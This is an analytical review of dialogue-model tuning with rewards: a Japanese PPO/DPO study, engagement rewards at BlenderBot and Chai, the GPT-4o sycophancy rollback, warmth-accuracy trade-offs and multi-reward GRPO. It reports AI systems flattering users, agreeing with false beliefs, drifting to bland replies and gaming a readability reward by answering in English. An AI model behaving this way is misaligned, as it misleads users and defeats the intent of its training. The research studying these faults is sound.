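The two dialogue models, calm2-7b-chat from CyberAgent and youri-7b-chat from rinna, are open Japanese chat models with 7 billion parameters. The paper calls them calm and youri. The team used scores from a multi-metric reward model to tune each one on a single metric at a time, once with PPO and once with DPO, which produced 48 tuned models. Because no run combined metrics, the results can't show whether one agent could improve on all twelve impressions at once.

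The reward scores can't show side effects either, because the paper reports each tuned model's score only on the metric it was tuned for. A model tuned for enjoyability, for example, may have become less consistent without anyone noticing. Scoring the twelve DPO versions of calm on all twelve metrics would have produced 144 scores, of which the paper reports 12.

The training conversations came from JEmpatheticDialogues, which has 20,000 four-turn dialogues. Japanese speakers wrote each one by starting from one of 32 emotion words and making up a situation to match. The team used 16,000 dialogues for training and 2,000 each for validation and testing. The dialogues are much shorter than the 32-turn chats used to train the reward model. An agent has little chance to contradict itself or keep returning to a favourite subject in four turns, so the reward model had to score consistency and topic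 with much less evidence than the users who scored those chats had.

In each DPO pair, the accepted reply only had to beat one other reply from the same untuned model. Since the rater found the untuned models' replies fairly unnatural on average, many accepted replies were probably unnatural too.

DPO also got far more training than PPO. It went through the data 120 times, while PPO went through it twice, as in OpenAI's original work on human feedback. If each conversation supplied one example, DPO saw about 7,500 batches and PPO about 125. From each DPO run, the team kept the version with the lowest training loss. That version fitted the stored pairs best but may not have done best on new conversations.

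### One rater, three replies

For each metric, one rater read 100 conversations, each followed by replies from the untuned, PPO and DPO models. The rater scored every reply for naturalness and ranked the three on the target impression.

吉田 and colleagues reprint the original instructions, in which a naturalness score of 2 means "somewhat unnatural", 3 means "neither" and 4 means "somewhat natural". An average below 3 is therefore on the unnatural side of neutral. The English paper instead labels the middle of the scale "somewhat undesirable".

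For the ranking, the rater had to ignore naturalness and fluency and consider only the questionnaire statement. This is a sensible way to keep one general opinion from deciding both results, but it can't work for humanness, because the humanness statement is about whether the system's replies were "humanlike and natural".

Other statements are hard for an outsider to judge at all. "I want to talk with this system again" was meant for people who had just talked with one. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* found that users preferred systems whose style seemed similar to their own, but that third-party raters judged this similarity differently, which is a reason to doubt that outsiders can answer for users here.

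### Reward and perplexity

Averaged over the twelve runs in each group, the results look like this:

| | Reward (0–10) | Perplexity | Rank on target impression (1 is best) | Naturalness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calm, untuned | 5.24 | 39.0 | 2.03 | 2.47 |
| calm, PPO | 5.25 | 41.6 | 1.80 | 2.58 |
| calm, DPO | 5.82 | 32.7 | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| youri, untuned | 5.07 | 22.5 | 1.82 | 2.08 |
| youri, PPO | 5.04 | 111.4 | 1.82 | 1.80 |
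| youri, DPO | 5.49 | 21.0 | 1.59 | 2.04 |

DPO raised the reward in all 24 runs, by 0.30 to 0.76 points. The same reward model had chosen the accepted replies for training, so the increase shows that DPO worked, but it doesn't show that users would have a better impression.

PPO raised the reward in nine runs, lowered it in eight and left it unchanged in seven. For calm, it never moved the reward by more than 0.04. Two passes may have been too few, or the KL penalty, whose strength the paper doesn't give, may have been too strong. These results are therefore weak evidence about what PPO can do with these rewards.

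Perplexity fell in 21 of the 24 DPO runs and rose in 23 of the 24 PPO runs. Yoshida and colleagues explain that DPO adapts the model to text the untuned model wrote, while PPO adapts it to the reward model. Since they also used the untuned model to measure perplexity, this test favored DPO.

In some runs, perplexity was almost unrelated to naturalness. Tuning youri for personality with DPO cut perplexity from 21.95 to 12.53, but naturalness only went from 2.08 to 2.09. Tuning youri for ease with PPO raised perplexity from 22.28 to 913.52, yet the rater found its replies slightly more natural (1.77) than those of the DPO model (1.68), which had a perplexity of 22.94. If the team averaged perplexity over replies, a few bizarre replies could explain the huge figure. With 99 replies at 22 and one at about 89,000, the average would be about 913.

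### Did the target impressions improve?

The rankings are the only check on the impressions that doesn't rely on the reward model. With DPO, the average rank on the target impression improved in 20 of 24 runs, so in most cases a higher reward went with an impression a person could notice.

Ease was a clear exception. DPO raised its reward from 6.71 to 7.24 for calm and from 6.60 to 6.96 for youri, but the rater thought the tuned replies made it harder to keep the conversation going. The average rank worsened from 1.74 to 2.01 for calm and from 1.73 to 1.90 for youri. Tuning calm on agency produced the largest reward gain of all 24 runs, 0.76 points, but its rank also worsened, from 1.76 to 1.84, so in these runs the reward didn't reliably indicate improvement even on its own metric.

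PPO also improved the rank in 20 of 24 runs, including all twelve for calm, but the reward hardly changed. Either the rater saw improvements that the reward model did not detect, or the rankings partly reflect something other than the target impression, such as a general liking for certain replies.

The paper's win rates make the tuned models look better than the average ranks do, because ties count as wins. When the team tuned youri for consistency with PPO, its average rank worsened from 1.48 to 1.66, but its win rate was still 65%. Ties were common, and in youri's agency runs at least 41 of the 100 conversations must have had one. The three ranks for a conversation add up to 6 without ties and to 3 in a three-way tie, and the average ranks for those runs add up to 4.79.

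### Naturalness, run by run

The two dialogue models reacted very differently. The table gives each untuned model's naturalness rating and how far each kind of tuning moved it:

| Target metric | calm, untuned | Change with PPO | Change with DPO | youri, untuned | Change with PPO | Change with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.48 | +0.01 | +0.37 | 2.12 | +0.13 | −0.16 |
| Attentiveness | 2.45 | +0.21 | +0.19 | 2.33 | −0.66 | +0.11 |
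| Consistency | 2.42 | +0.26 | +0.18 | 1.91 | −0.39 | +0.01 |
| Ease | 2.48 | −0.11 | +0.13 | 1.97 | −0.20 | −0.29 |
| Empathetic | 2.39 | +0.36 | +0.75 | 1.93 | −0.46 | +0.04 |
| Emotion | 2.46 | +0.05 | +0.46 | 2.03 | −0.35 | −0.04 |
| Enjoyability | 2.48 | +0.15 | +0.15 | 1.95 | −0.24 | −0.06 |
| Humanness | 2.43 | −0.07 | +0.17 | 2.02 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| Personality | 2.48 | +0.23 | +0.03 | 2.08 | −0.38 | +0.01 |
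| Respeak | 2.53 | +0.05 | +0.33 | 2.26 | +0.31 | +0.10 |
| Topic | 2.50 | −0.08 | −0.06 | 2.13 | −0.59 | −0.36 |
| Trust | 2.49 | +0.29 | +0.59 | 2.17 | −0.26 | +0.29 |

DPO raised naturalness in 11 of 12 runs for calm but only 6 of 12 for youri. PPO raised it in 9 of 12 runs for calm and lowered it in 10 of 12 for youri. DPO's replies were more natural than PPO's in 17 of the 24 runs, less natural in six and equally natural in one.

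Even the models that tuning improved weren't very natural. Only two of the 48 tuned models scored above the neutral 3: the versions of calm tuned with DPO on the empathetic and trust scores.

Yoshida and colleagues report no significance tests, but the ratings of the untuned models give a rough idea of the noise. The untuned model is the same in every row, so any variation in its ratings comes from chance, the choice of conversations or shifts in the rater's standards. For calm, these ratings range from 2.39 to 2.53, a spread of 0.14, and nine of the eleven DPO gains are larger than that. For youri, they range from 1.91 to 2.33, a spread of 0.42. None of youri's DPO changes is that large, but three of its PPO changes are, and all three are falls (attentiveness, empathetic and topic). These spreads probably overstate the noise, since the rater saw all three replies to the same conversation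 side by side.

Another rough test is to treat each run as a coin toss. If tuning had no effect, 11 or more rises out of 12 would occur about 0.3% of the time, and 17 or more out of 24 about 3% of the time. But one person's taste affected every result and several metrics overlap, so the runs were not independent and the evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. The team also trained each combination only once, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues ran each of their single-reward experiments five times, which shows how much results vary by chance.

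### The published conclusion

Yoshida and colleagues write that both PPO and DPO improved naturalness over the untuned models. The evidence is fairly good for DPO with calm. With PPO, the average rose from 2.47 to 2.58 for calm but fell from 2.08 to 1.80 for youri. Over all 24 comparisons, the untuned models averaged 2.27, PPO 2.19 and DPO 2.39.

The paper's results section reports that the untuned and DPO versions of youri did best. Each came first in five of the twelve rows, and the PPO version came first in two. But the abstract and conclusion mention only the improvement, not that it depended on the starting model.

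The 2026 journal version keeps the same conclusion. In its abstract, Yoshida and colleagues report that tuning with the trained reward model improved the impressions and made the replies more natural, in both automatic and human evaluations. The abstract doesn't distinguish between the starting models or the training methods.

It is unclear why calm gained and youri didn't. Youri started lower, so it had more room to improve. But its own pairs may have been less useful for tuning, because choosing the better of two replies helps less when both are poor. The experiment can't test this, since the two models differ in many other ways.

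### Empathetic, topic and humanness

**Empathetic.** With DPO, calm's naturalness rose from 2.39 to 3.14, the largest gain of all 48 runs. Reward also rose from 4.77 to 5.17, perplexity fell from 38.62 to 30.41, and the average rank improved from 2.19 to 1.44. The rater ranked the tuned reply equal to or above the untuned one in 84% of conversations. The training dialogues, which were about emotional situations, may have suited this metric because it measures whether the user could empathise with what the system said.

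The same recipe did much less for youri. Its reward rose by 0.31 and its rank improved from 1.97 to 1.63, but its naturalness rose only from 1.93 to 1.97. With PPO, youri's rank on this metric also improved, to 1.80, but its naturalness fell to 1.47, the lowest rating in the study, so its replies were easier to empathise with but fit the conversation less well.

Tuning youri for the topic score with DPO raised the reward from 4.75 to 5.23 and improved the average rank from 1.77 to 1.36, which equaled the best rank in the study. The tuned model did seem to have something to talk about, but naturalness fell from 2.13 to 1.77 and perplexity rose from 21.95 to 26.91.

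The topic target itself can conflict with naturalness. Someone who has just described a bad day probably wants a response to that, and an agent quick to raise its own subject will seem out of place. Overoptimisation is not the obvious explanation here, because the reward model worked as intended. Calm's naturalness also fell slightly when the team tuned it for topic, from 2.50 to 2.44 with DPO and to 2.42 with PPO, so topic is the only metric for which naturalness fell in all four runs.

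**Humanness.** Of the twelve statements, this is the only one that mentions naturalness, so it ought to be the safest choice for raising it. Naturalness rose in just one of its four runs:

| | Reward | Rank on humanness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm, untuned | 6.31 | 1.99 | 2.43 |
| calm, PPO | 6.34 | 1.73 | 2.36 |
| calm, DPO | 6.80 | 1.91 | 2.60 |
| youri, untuned | 6.18 | 1.70 | 2.02 |
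| youri, PPO | 6.10 | 2.26 | 1.80 |
| youri, DPO | 6.48 | 1.49 | 1.98 |

DPO raised calm's naturalness by 0.17, but nearly every other reward also raised it, seven of them by more. The version of calm that seemed most human to the rater was also the least natural. That may be because the rater tried to set naturalness aside when ranking, as instructed, or because the two qualities differ. A slip or an abrupt change of subject can make a speaker seem human without fitting the conversation.

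### Accuracy mattered more than the size of the gain

The runs with the largest reward gains did not have the largest naturalness gains, though they should have if a higher reward made replies more natural. Across the twelve DPO runs, the correlation between the two gains is −0.30 for calm and −0.18 for youri. With only twelve runs, neither figure is clearly different from zero. A one-point gain may also mean more on some metrics than on others.

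The reward model's accuracy on each metric is a much better guide. The metrics fall neatly into two groups of six:

| Target metrics | Correlation with users' ratings | Average change in calm's naturalness with DPO | Average change in youri's naturalness with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, attentiveness, empathetic, respeak, consistency, emotion | 0.82 to 0.89 | +0.42 | +0.09 |
| Agency, ease, enjoyability, humanness, topic, personality | 0.76 to 0.79 | +0.13 | −0.15 |

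For youri, naturalness rose in five of the six runs in the more accurate group and fell in five of the six in the less accurate group. Across all twelve metrics, the correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the naturalness gain from DPO was 0.70 for calm and 0.75 for youri. Trust, which the reward model predicted best, was the only metric where DPO raised naturalness by more than 0.2 points for both models.

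Yoshida and colleagues don't discuss this pattern, but it has a plausible cause. A more accurate reward model is more likely to accept the better reply, and people who liked a conversation probably also found it natural. The pattern also agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that better reward models allow more optimisation before quality falls.

However, this pattern was found after the fact in twelve metrics. The team tested accuracy on about 160 conversations, so each correlation is uncertain by several hundredths, and the cutoff between 0.79 and 0.82 means little in itself. With PPO, the pattern appears for calm but not for youri. A proper test would train several reward models of different accuracy for the same metric and tune on each. This would rule out the possibility that trust and empathy suit short emotional conversations better than topic does.

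### The drift to dull responses

Many replies that scored highly just for being reasonably natural were bland. 吉田 and colleagues give examples that translate as "Yes, that's right" and "I think that's good". They observed that the models' output shifted towards such replies as PPO training went on.

They trace the drift to the questionnaire ratings, which partly reflect naturalness even when they are meant to measure another metric. Suppose the topic score is the average of what a reply deserves for topic and for naturalness. A safe "Yes, that's right" might deserve 2 for topic and 8 for naturalness, so it scores 5. A clumsy attempt to bring up a film might deserve 6 for topic and 3 for naturalness, so it scores 4.5. Training on this score favours the safe reply, although the agent was supposed to learn to bring up topics.

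DPO trains on pairs of replies from the untuned model, while PPO trains on the model's latest replies, which could explain why the team noticed the drift mainly with PPO. If the untuned model gives a dull response 5% of the time, about 10% of the DPO pairs will contain one, however long training lasts. With PPO, once dull responses make up 30% of the model's replies, they also make up 30% of what the reward model scores. Each update can then reinforce them further, and there are fewer interesting replies left to reward.

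But this account doesn't fit all of the team's own figures. If dull responses earned high scores and PPO produced more of them, the average reward should have risen, but it barely moved. Perhaps dull responses were safe choices that scored only about as well as the replies they replaced, but then it is unclear why PPO produced more of them.

Perplexity is a second difficulty, because stock phrases are normally easy to predict and PPO made replies harder to predict in nearly every run. Short replies might explain this, since a chat model that usually writes several sentences could give a low probability to stopping after "Yes". If it gives "Yes" a probability of 5% and stopping there a probability of 2%, the perplexity of the two tokens is about 32, provided the calculation includes the token that ends the reply. A few broken replies among many dull ones would also raise the average. The paper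 reports neither the length of the replies nor the share that were dull, so both explanations are guesses.

Dull responses also make the naturalness ratings harder to interpret. The rater judged whether a reply fitted the conversation, and "Yes, that's right" fits after many remarks. Some of calm's gains could therefore come from safer replies instead of better ones. This is most likely for PPO, which raised calm's naturalness in nine runs with almost no gain in reward. The test had no question about whether a reply was interesting or specific, and a rater who reads a single reply can't notice that an agent gives the same one every time.

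Yoshida and colleagues name two remedies, a purer measure of each impression and attention to the variety of the replies. Another possibility is to change where the preference pairs come from. *Persona-Consistent Dialogue Generation via Pseudo Preference Tuning* (2025) also used DPO, but took the accepted reply from the original dataset and generated the rejected one by giving the model a persona from another conversation. The tuned model's replies were more consistent and more natural than those of models trained by ordinary fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning with a reward for agreeing with the persona. This method doesn't need a reward model to choose between two doubtful replies, and it accepts a dull reply only if the dataset contains it.

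## User approval as a reward in deployed chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Yoshida and colleagues had their dialogue models judged by a rater who never talked to them, but companies that run public chatbots have evidence from the users themselves, who answer, leave, ask for a different reply or press a thumbs-up button. Jaques and colleagues had already found on a small scale that a chatbot trained on such reactions can please people from moment to moment while its quality ratings fall. From 2023, developers used similar rewards in chatbots with millions of users.

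### Learning from the next message

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) labelled 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, as good or bad according to the user's next message. Under the simplest rule, a reply was good if the user answered at all. Other rules required an answer of at least 5 or 20 words, or one of at least 5 words that was also positive or joyful. For each rule, the team trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation up to that point.

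The team did not retrain BlenderBot. The chatbot wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked the one most likely to get the desired reaction. Five crowdworkers compared each chosen reply with an ordinary BlenderBot reply, and the majority decided. GPT-3.5 then labelled the replies for several kinds of behaviour, agreeing with the researchers' own labels more than 90% of the time. In the table, "lead" is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost:

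| Reaction the classifier looked for | Lead | Asks for information | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% |
| Any answer | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21.0% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 56.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| At least 5 words, positive or neutral | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 21.0% |
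| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% | 20.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 22.5% |

Only selecting for users' long answers and selecting for joy produced leads that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Choosing replies that users were likely to answer brought no improvement and the most controversy. Pang and colleagues suspect that some of these replies provoked people into writing back. Selecting for length made unfriendly replies more common, which may be because a long answer can also be a complaint.

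Some of these differences are small. The percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests that each row describes 200 replies. If so, selecting for long answers raised the number of unfriendly replies from 18 to 25, which could easily be chance. Selecting for joy cut controversial replies from 34 to 17, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the replies selected for joy also had the highest rate of insincerity in the table.

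Every signal also made BlenderBot ask for information more often. With three of them, the share of replies that asked off-topic questions rose from 3% to 8%, perhaps because even an irrelevant question keeps people talking. The team also tried to reward success over the whole conversation, measured by how many turns or words users went on to write, but could not train a classifier to predict either count well enough.

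### Rewarding conversations that last

Chai is an app where people chat with characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional heroes. Its developers wanted users to stay longer and come back. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models on signs of interest, such as whether the user continued the conversation or asked for the reply to be rewritten. The chatbot generated several candidate replies, and the reward model selected one.

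The team tested the system on live users, with groups of at least 10,000 new users for the retention tests. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and the share of new users who were still active a month later rose by more than 30%. That increase is relative, so a share of 10% would have risen to more than 13%. Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

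A developer with several metrics can either train a separate reward model for each signal and add up the scores, or train one model on a combined target. Chai Research reports on its blog that separate models were more complicated to run and gave no significantly better results, so it used one model. The best target combined whether the user asked for a new reply with whether the conversation ended.

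One of Chai's labels, like the simplest rule in the BlenderBot study, counts a reply as good if the user answers it. A small reward model trained on this label made Chai conversations 8.8% longer, but crowdworkers in the BlenderBot study liked replies chosen using the same rule no better than ordinary ones. Longer conversations therefore do not necessarily contain better replies, although the two groups of users also wanted different things. For example, users may welcome a provocative remark from a fictional villain but not from a general chatbot.

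Irvine and colleagues considered human evaluation subjective, expensive and hard to scale, so they did not ask raters to judge the replies. Their results show that the reward kept people talking, but not whether the replies became more natural.

### What users notice and raters miss

User reactions still have advantages over hired raters' judgments. Tsuta and colleagues found that a model trained on outsiders' ratings poorly predicted how the participants themselves felt. A user knows whether they found a joke funny or whether the chatbot misunderstood a remark about their sister. Users also experience the whole conversation, so if someone leaves after receiving "Yes, that's right" five times, their leaving is evidence against the fifth reply.

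The amount of data is also far beyond what researchers could pay for. At the time of its blog post, Chai produced 70 million replies a day. Users asked for a new version of about 20% of them, edited 3% and gave star ratings to 1%. The requests for new versions alone amount to about 14 million judgements a day from the people the chatbot is supposed to serve. Pang and colleagues similarly argue for using ordinary conversations because the people in them resemble future users more closely than crowdworkers do, and their reactions need no extra labelling.

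User reactions can be hard to interpret. A person may stop chatting because dinner is ready, or because they wanted a train time and got it in one answer. A request for a new reply is clearer, since it usually means the first one was unsatisfactory. The ambiguity of a thumbs-up is more troublesome, because people may press it when a reply is useful or when it tells them they are right.

### The GPT-4o update

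In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) described its replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

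OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. For this update, it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also changed how the model used feedback and memory, and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

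A weighted sum shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and a reward for user approval scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. These numbers are invented:

| Weight on main reward | Weight on approval | Honest reply's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

Training favours the flattering reply once approval has more than a third of the weight, even though the main reward has not become less accurate and nobody has decided to reward flattery.

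Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed that risk for some time, but the launch process did not include a test for it.

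OpenAI had favourable numbers but also an unexplained unease about the update, and it released the update because users had responded well. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on AI research, wrote that OpenAI could check hundreds of signals before a release, and that relying on qualitative judgements feels risky. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were a weak check for flattery because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other things, and the new reward came from the same kind of vote. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model that learns to flatter from their votes will also pass a test based on those votes. Chai's experiments have a similar limitation, since they rewarded replies that kept a conversation going and then measured conversation length.

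OpenAI has not published the reward weights, the size of the A/B gains or an experiment with the thumbs reward removed. Its explanation is plausible, but the vote data may have mattered less than the other changes. The company saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases.

User feedback also helped expose the problem. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and monitored feedback and internal signals for the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began rolling back fully to the previous version.

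The company then announced that problems with personality, reliability or deception could block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help reduce praise that users soon find tiresome, but a person could also be satisfied for months with a chatbot that always agrees with them.

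### Natural but sycophantic

Sycophancy and unnaturalness are separate faults. In an invented example, a user writes, "I'm quitting tomorrow to open a café. I haven't done the sums yet."

| Reply | Natural? | Sycophantic? |
|---|---|---|
| "Oh, do it! You'd be brilliant, and the sums can wait." | Yes | Yes |
| "A café sounds lovely. Could you do the sums before you quit?" | Yes | No |
| "Your decision demonstrates extraordinary vision and courage." | No | Yes |
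| "Financial projections are advisable prior to resignation." | No | No |

A rater who scores only naturalness might give the first two replies the same mark, or even find the first more human, since friends do say such things. Raising naturalness therefore does not prevent sycophancy, and removing sycophancy does not necessarily make a chatbot sound more natural.

The GPT-4o testers who objected to its tone may have noticed either fault. Exaggerated praise can sound artificial, so naturalness ratings would detect some of it. They would miss cases where the chatbot smoothly accepts a false premise. OpenAI's two accounts report no naturalness ratings, so they cannot show whether the update made conversation more or less natural.

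### Warmth and accuracy

Training a model to be warmer can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this on five models, from the small Llama-8B to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o make them warmer without changing the facts, and trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

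An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reprints the rewriting instructions, which specify empathy, reassurance and a casual tone "that feels natural rather than stiff". The team was therefore aiming for a kind of naturalness as well as warmth.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The effect grew when the user seemed sad or stated a wrong belief:

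| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong answer the user believed | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user says that they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. The abstract reports error-rate increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, which are larger than the average increase on any of the four sets of plain questions.

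Several checks point to warmth as the cause. Models trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style were about as accurate as before, or more accurate. The warm models still did well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, although Llama-8B scored 8.6 points lower on one of them. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

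This was imitation training, not training on a reward, so the result does not show that an empathy reward must make a model less accurate, but it does show a side effect that ratings of empathy and naturalness would miss. When Yoshida and colleagues tuned calm on the empathetic score, its naturalness improved more than in any of their other runs, but they did not test whether it had become more likely to accept false statements.

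The warm style also did not always produce natural replies. When one warm model was asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, its reply opened with an apology for an earlier mix-up that had not happened and thanks to the user for pointing it out. The reply then wrongly named John Swinney, who was the next leader.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They did not test either idea. They also caution that messages combining emotion, personal disclosure and a factual question may be rare in practice, in which case their tests would overstate the risk. But they trained on general conversations, and a companion app might train on much more emotional ones.

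### Style guidance in 2026

OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Agreement with the Spec is one factor the company considers when choosing rewards. When it announced an earlier version, OpenAI described the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and included advice on formatting and delivery.

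The Model Spec revision of 29 October 2026 organises the guidance around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to what people intend, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes new principles on following social norms and helping users to understand and decide for themselves.

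OpenAI's Model Spec still limits how far a model should go to please the user. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model may take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively and not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". A model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences, but should not treat its prediction as the user's decision.

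Mowshowitz objects to describing all the deleted material as style. The revision also removed or reduced guidance on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which he regards as matters of character. He says the Spec emphasizes rules and principles, while Anthropic's equivalent, the Claude Constitution, puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

Adapting style to the user makes sense for naturalness, since a reply that suits one person can sound stiff or overfamiliar to another. The new Spec therefore allows a model to infer how someone likes to be spoken to, but not which opinions they would like to hear. The warmth experiment suggests that training may not keep style and opinion separate, since training on examples rewritten only for style also made models agree with more false beliefs.

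The Spec describes OpenAI's goals, and the company says its models do not yet fully reflect them. OpenAI is trying new training methods to teach the five values and has promised to publish results.

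## Training text chat for human-likeness with several rewards, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI wants its models to adapt their style to each user, but other developers have given their chatbots the fixed goal of talking like a person. Yoshida and colleagues tuned each model on one impression at a time. By 2026, several teams were combining human-likeness with other rewards, such as accuracy, in a single training run.

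In these systems, "natural" usually means human-like, not just appropriate to the conversation. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) gives a reply four points for naturalness if its phrasing, rhythm and tone are highly human-like, and one point if it is clearly artificial. In *SocialRL* (2026), an LLM judge passes or fails each turn on six criteria, one of which is that the turn is concise and natural and doesn't end the conversation too early.

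### Scoring replies against one another

Most of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a cheaper relative of PPO that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. Instead of PPO's value model, GRPO uses the average score of a group of replies that the dialogue model writes to the same conversation. The advantage of reply $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

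The update then works as in PPO, usually with the same clipping and KL penalty. It uses only relative scores, so the best of eight poor replies still becomes more probable. If all eight are the same dull response, the model learns nothing from that conversation. *SocialRL* also argues that GRPO gives noisier estimates than PPO in long conversations, because a group average doesn't reflect the point each conversation has reached.

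Developers with several rewards usually add them up before calculating the advantage. A reward whose scores vary widely can then drown out the others. In this invented example, a judge rates four replies for naturalness out of 5 and completeness out of 20:

| Reply | Naturalness | Completeness | Total | Advantage from the total | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 9 | −0.78 | 0 |
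| B | 4 | 15 | 19 | +1.18 | +2 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 7 | −1.18 | −2 |
| D | 2 | 15 | 17 | +0.78 | 0 |

The standard deviation is 1 for naturalness and 5 for completeness. Training on the total favours D (complete but unnatural) over A (natural but incomplete), although nobody decided that completeness mattered more. The advantage correlates at 0.98 with completeness and only 0.20 with naturalness.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that GRPO favours rewards with a wide spread in this way. Their remedy is to normalise each reward $k$ separately and then add the results:

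$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{ik} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

In the table, both rewards then have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, and replies A and D come out level.

The team tested the method on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. A Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO to translate into easily readable Japanese learned to reply in English, which the readability program scored as very easy. In a similar test with Chinese, the share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% with GRPO and fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, GRPO's translations beat the untuned model's in 33.2% of cases, and MO-GRPO's beat them in 71.7%.

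Much of that difference came from a flaw in the readability reward. Once Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for using the wrong language, GRPO's win rate rose to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. They used no human raters. They also note that giving rewards equal influence is a poor choice when one matters more than another, as with safety and style.

### Easy rewards and hard ones

Separate normalisation also preserves information that summing the rewards loses. Suppose a group has two replies, each marked pass or fail on two tests, and one reply fails both. GRPO gives the same advantages whether the other reply passes one test or both. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that separate normalisation makes passing both count twice as much. They then normalise again across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. In a test of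 calling software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with their method, compared with 30.2% with GRPO.

Rewards can also differ in how hard they are to earn. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems and for keeping its answers short, it learned to shorten its answers within about 100 steps, and its accuracy fell at first. Halving the weight on length changed very little. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. On one set of competition problems, accuracy was 55.4% before training, 53.1% with the plain length reward and 57.7% with the conditional one. However, 12.3% of answers exceeded the length limit with the conditional reward, compared with 0.2% with the plain one.

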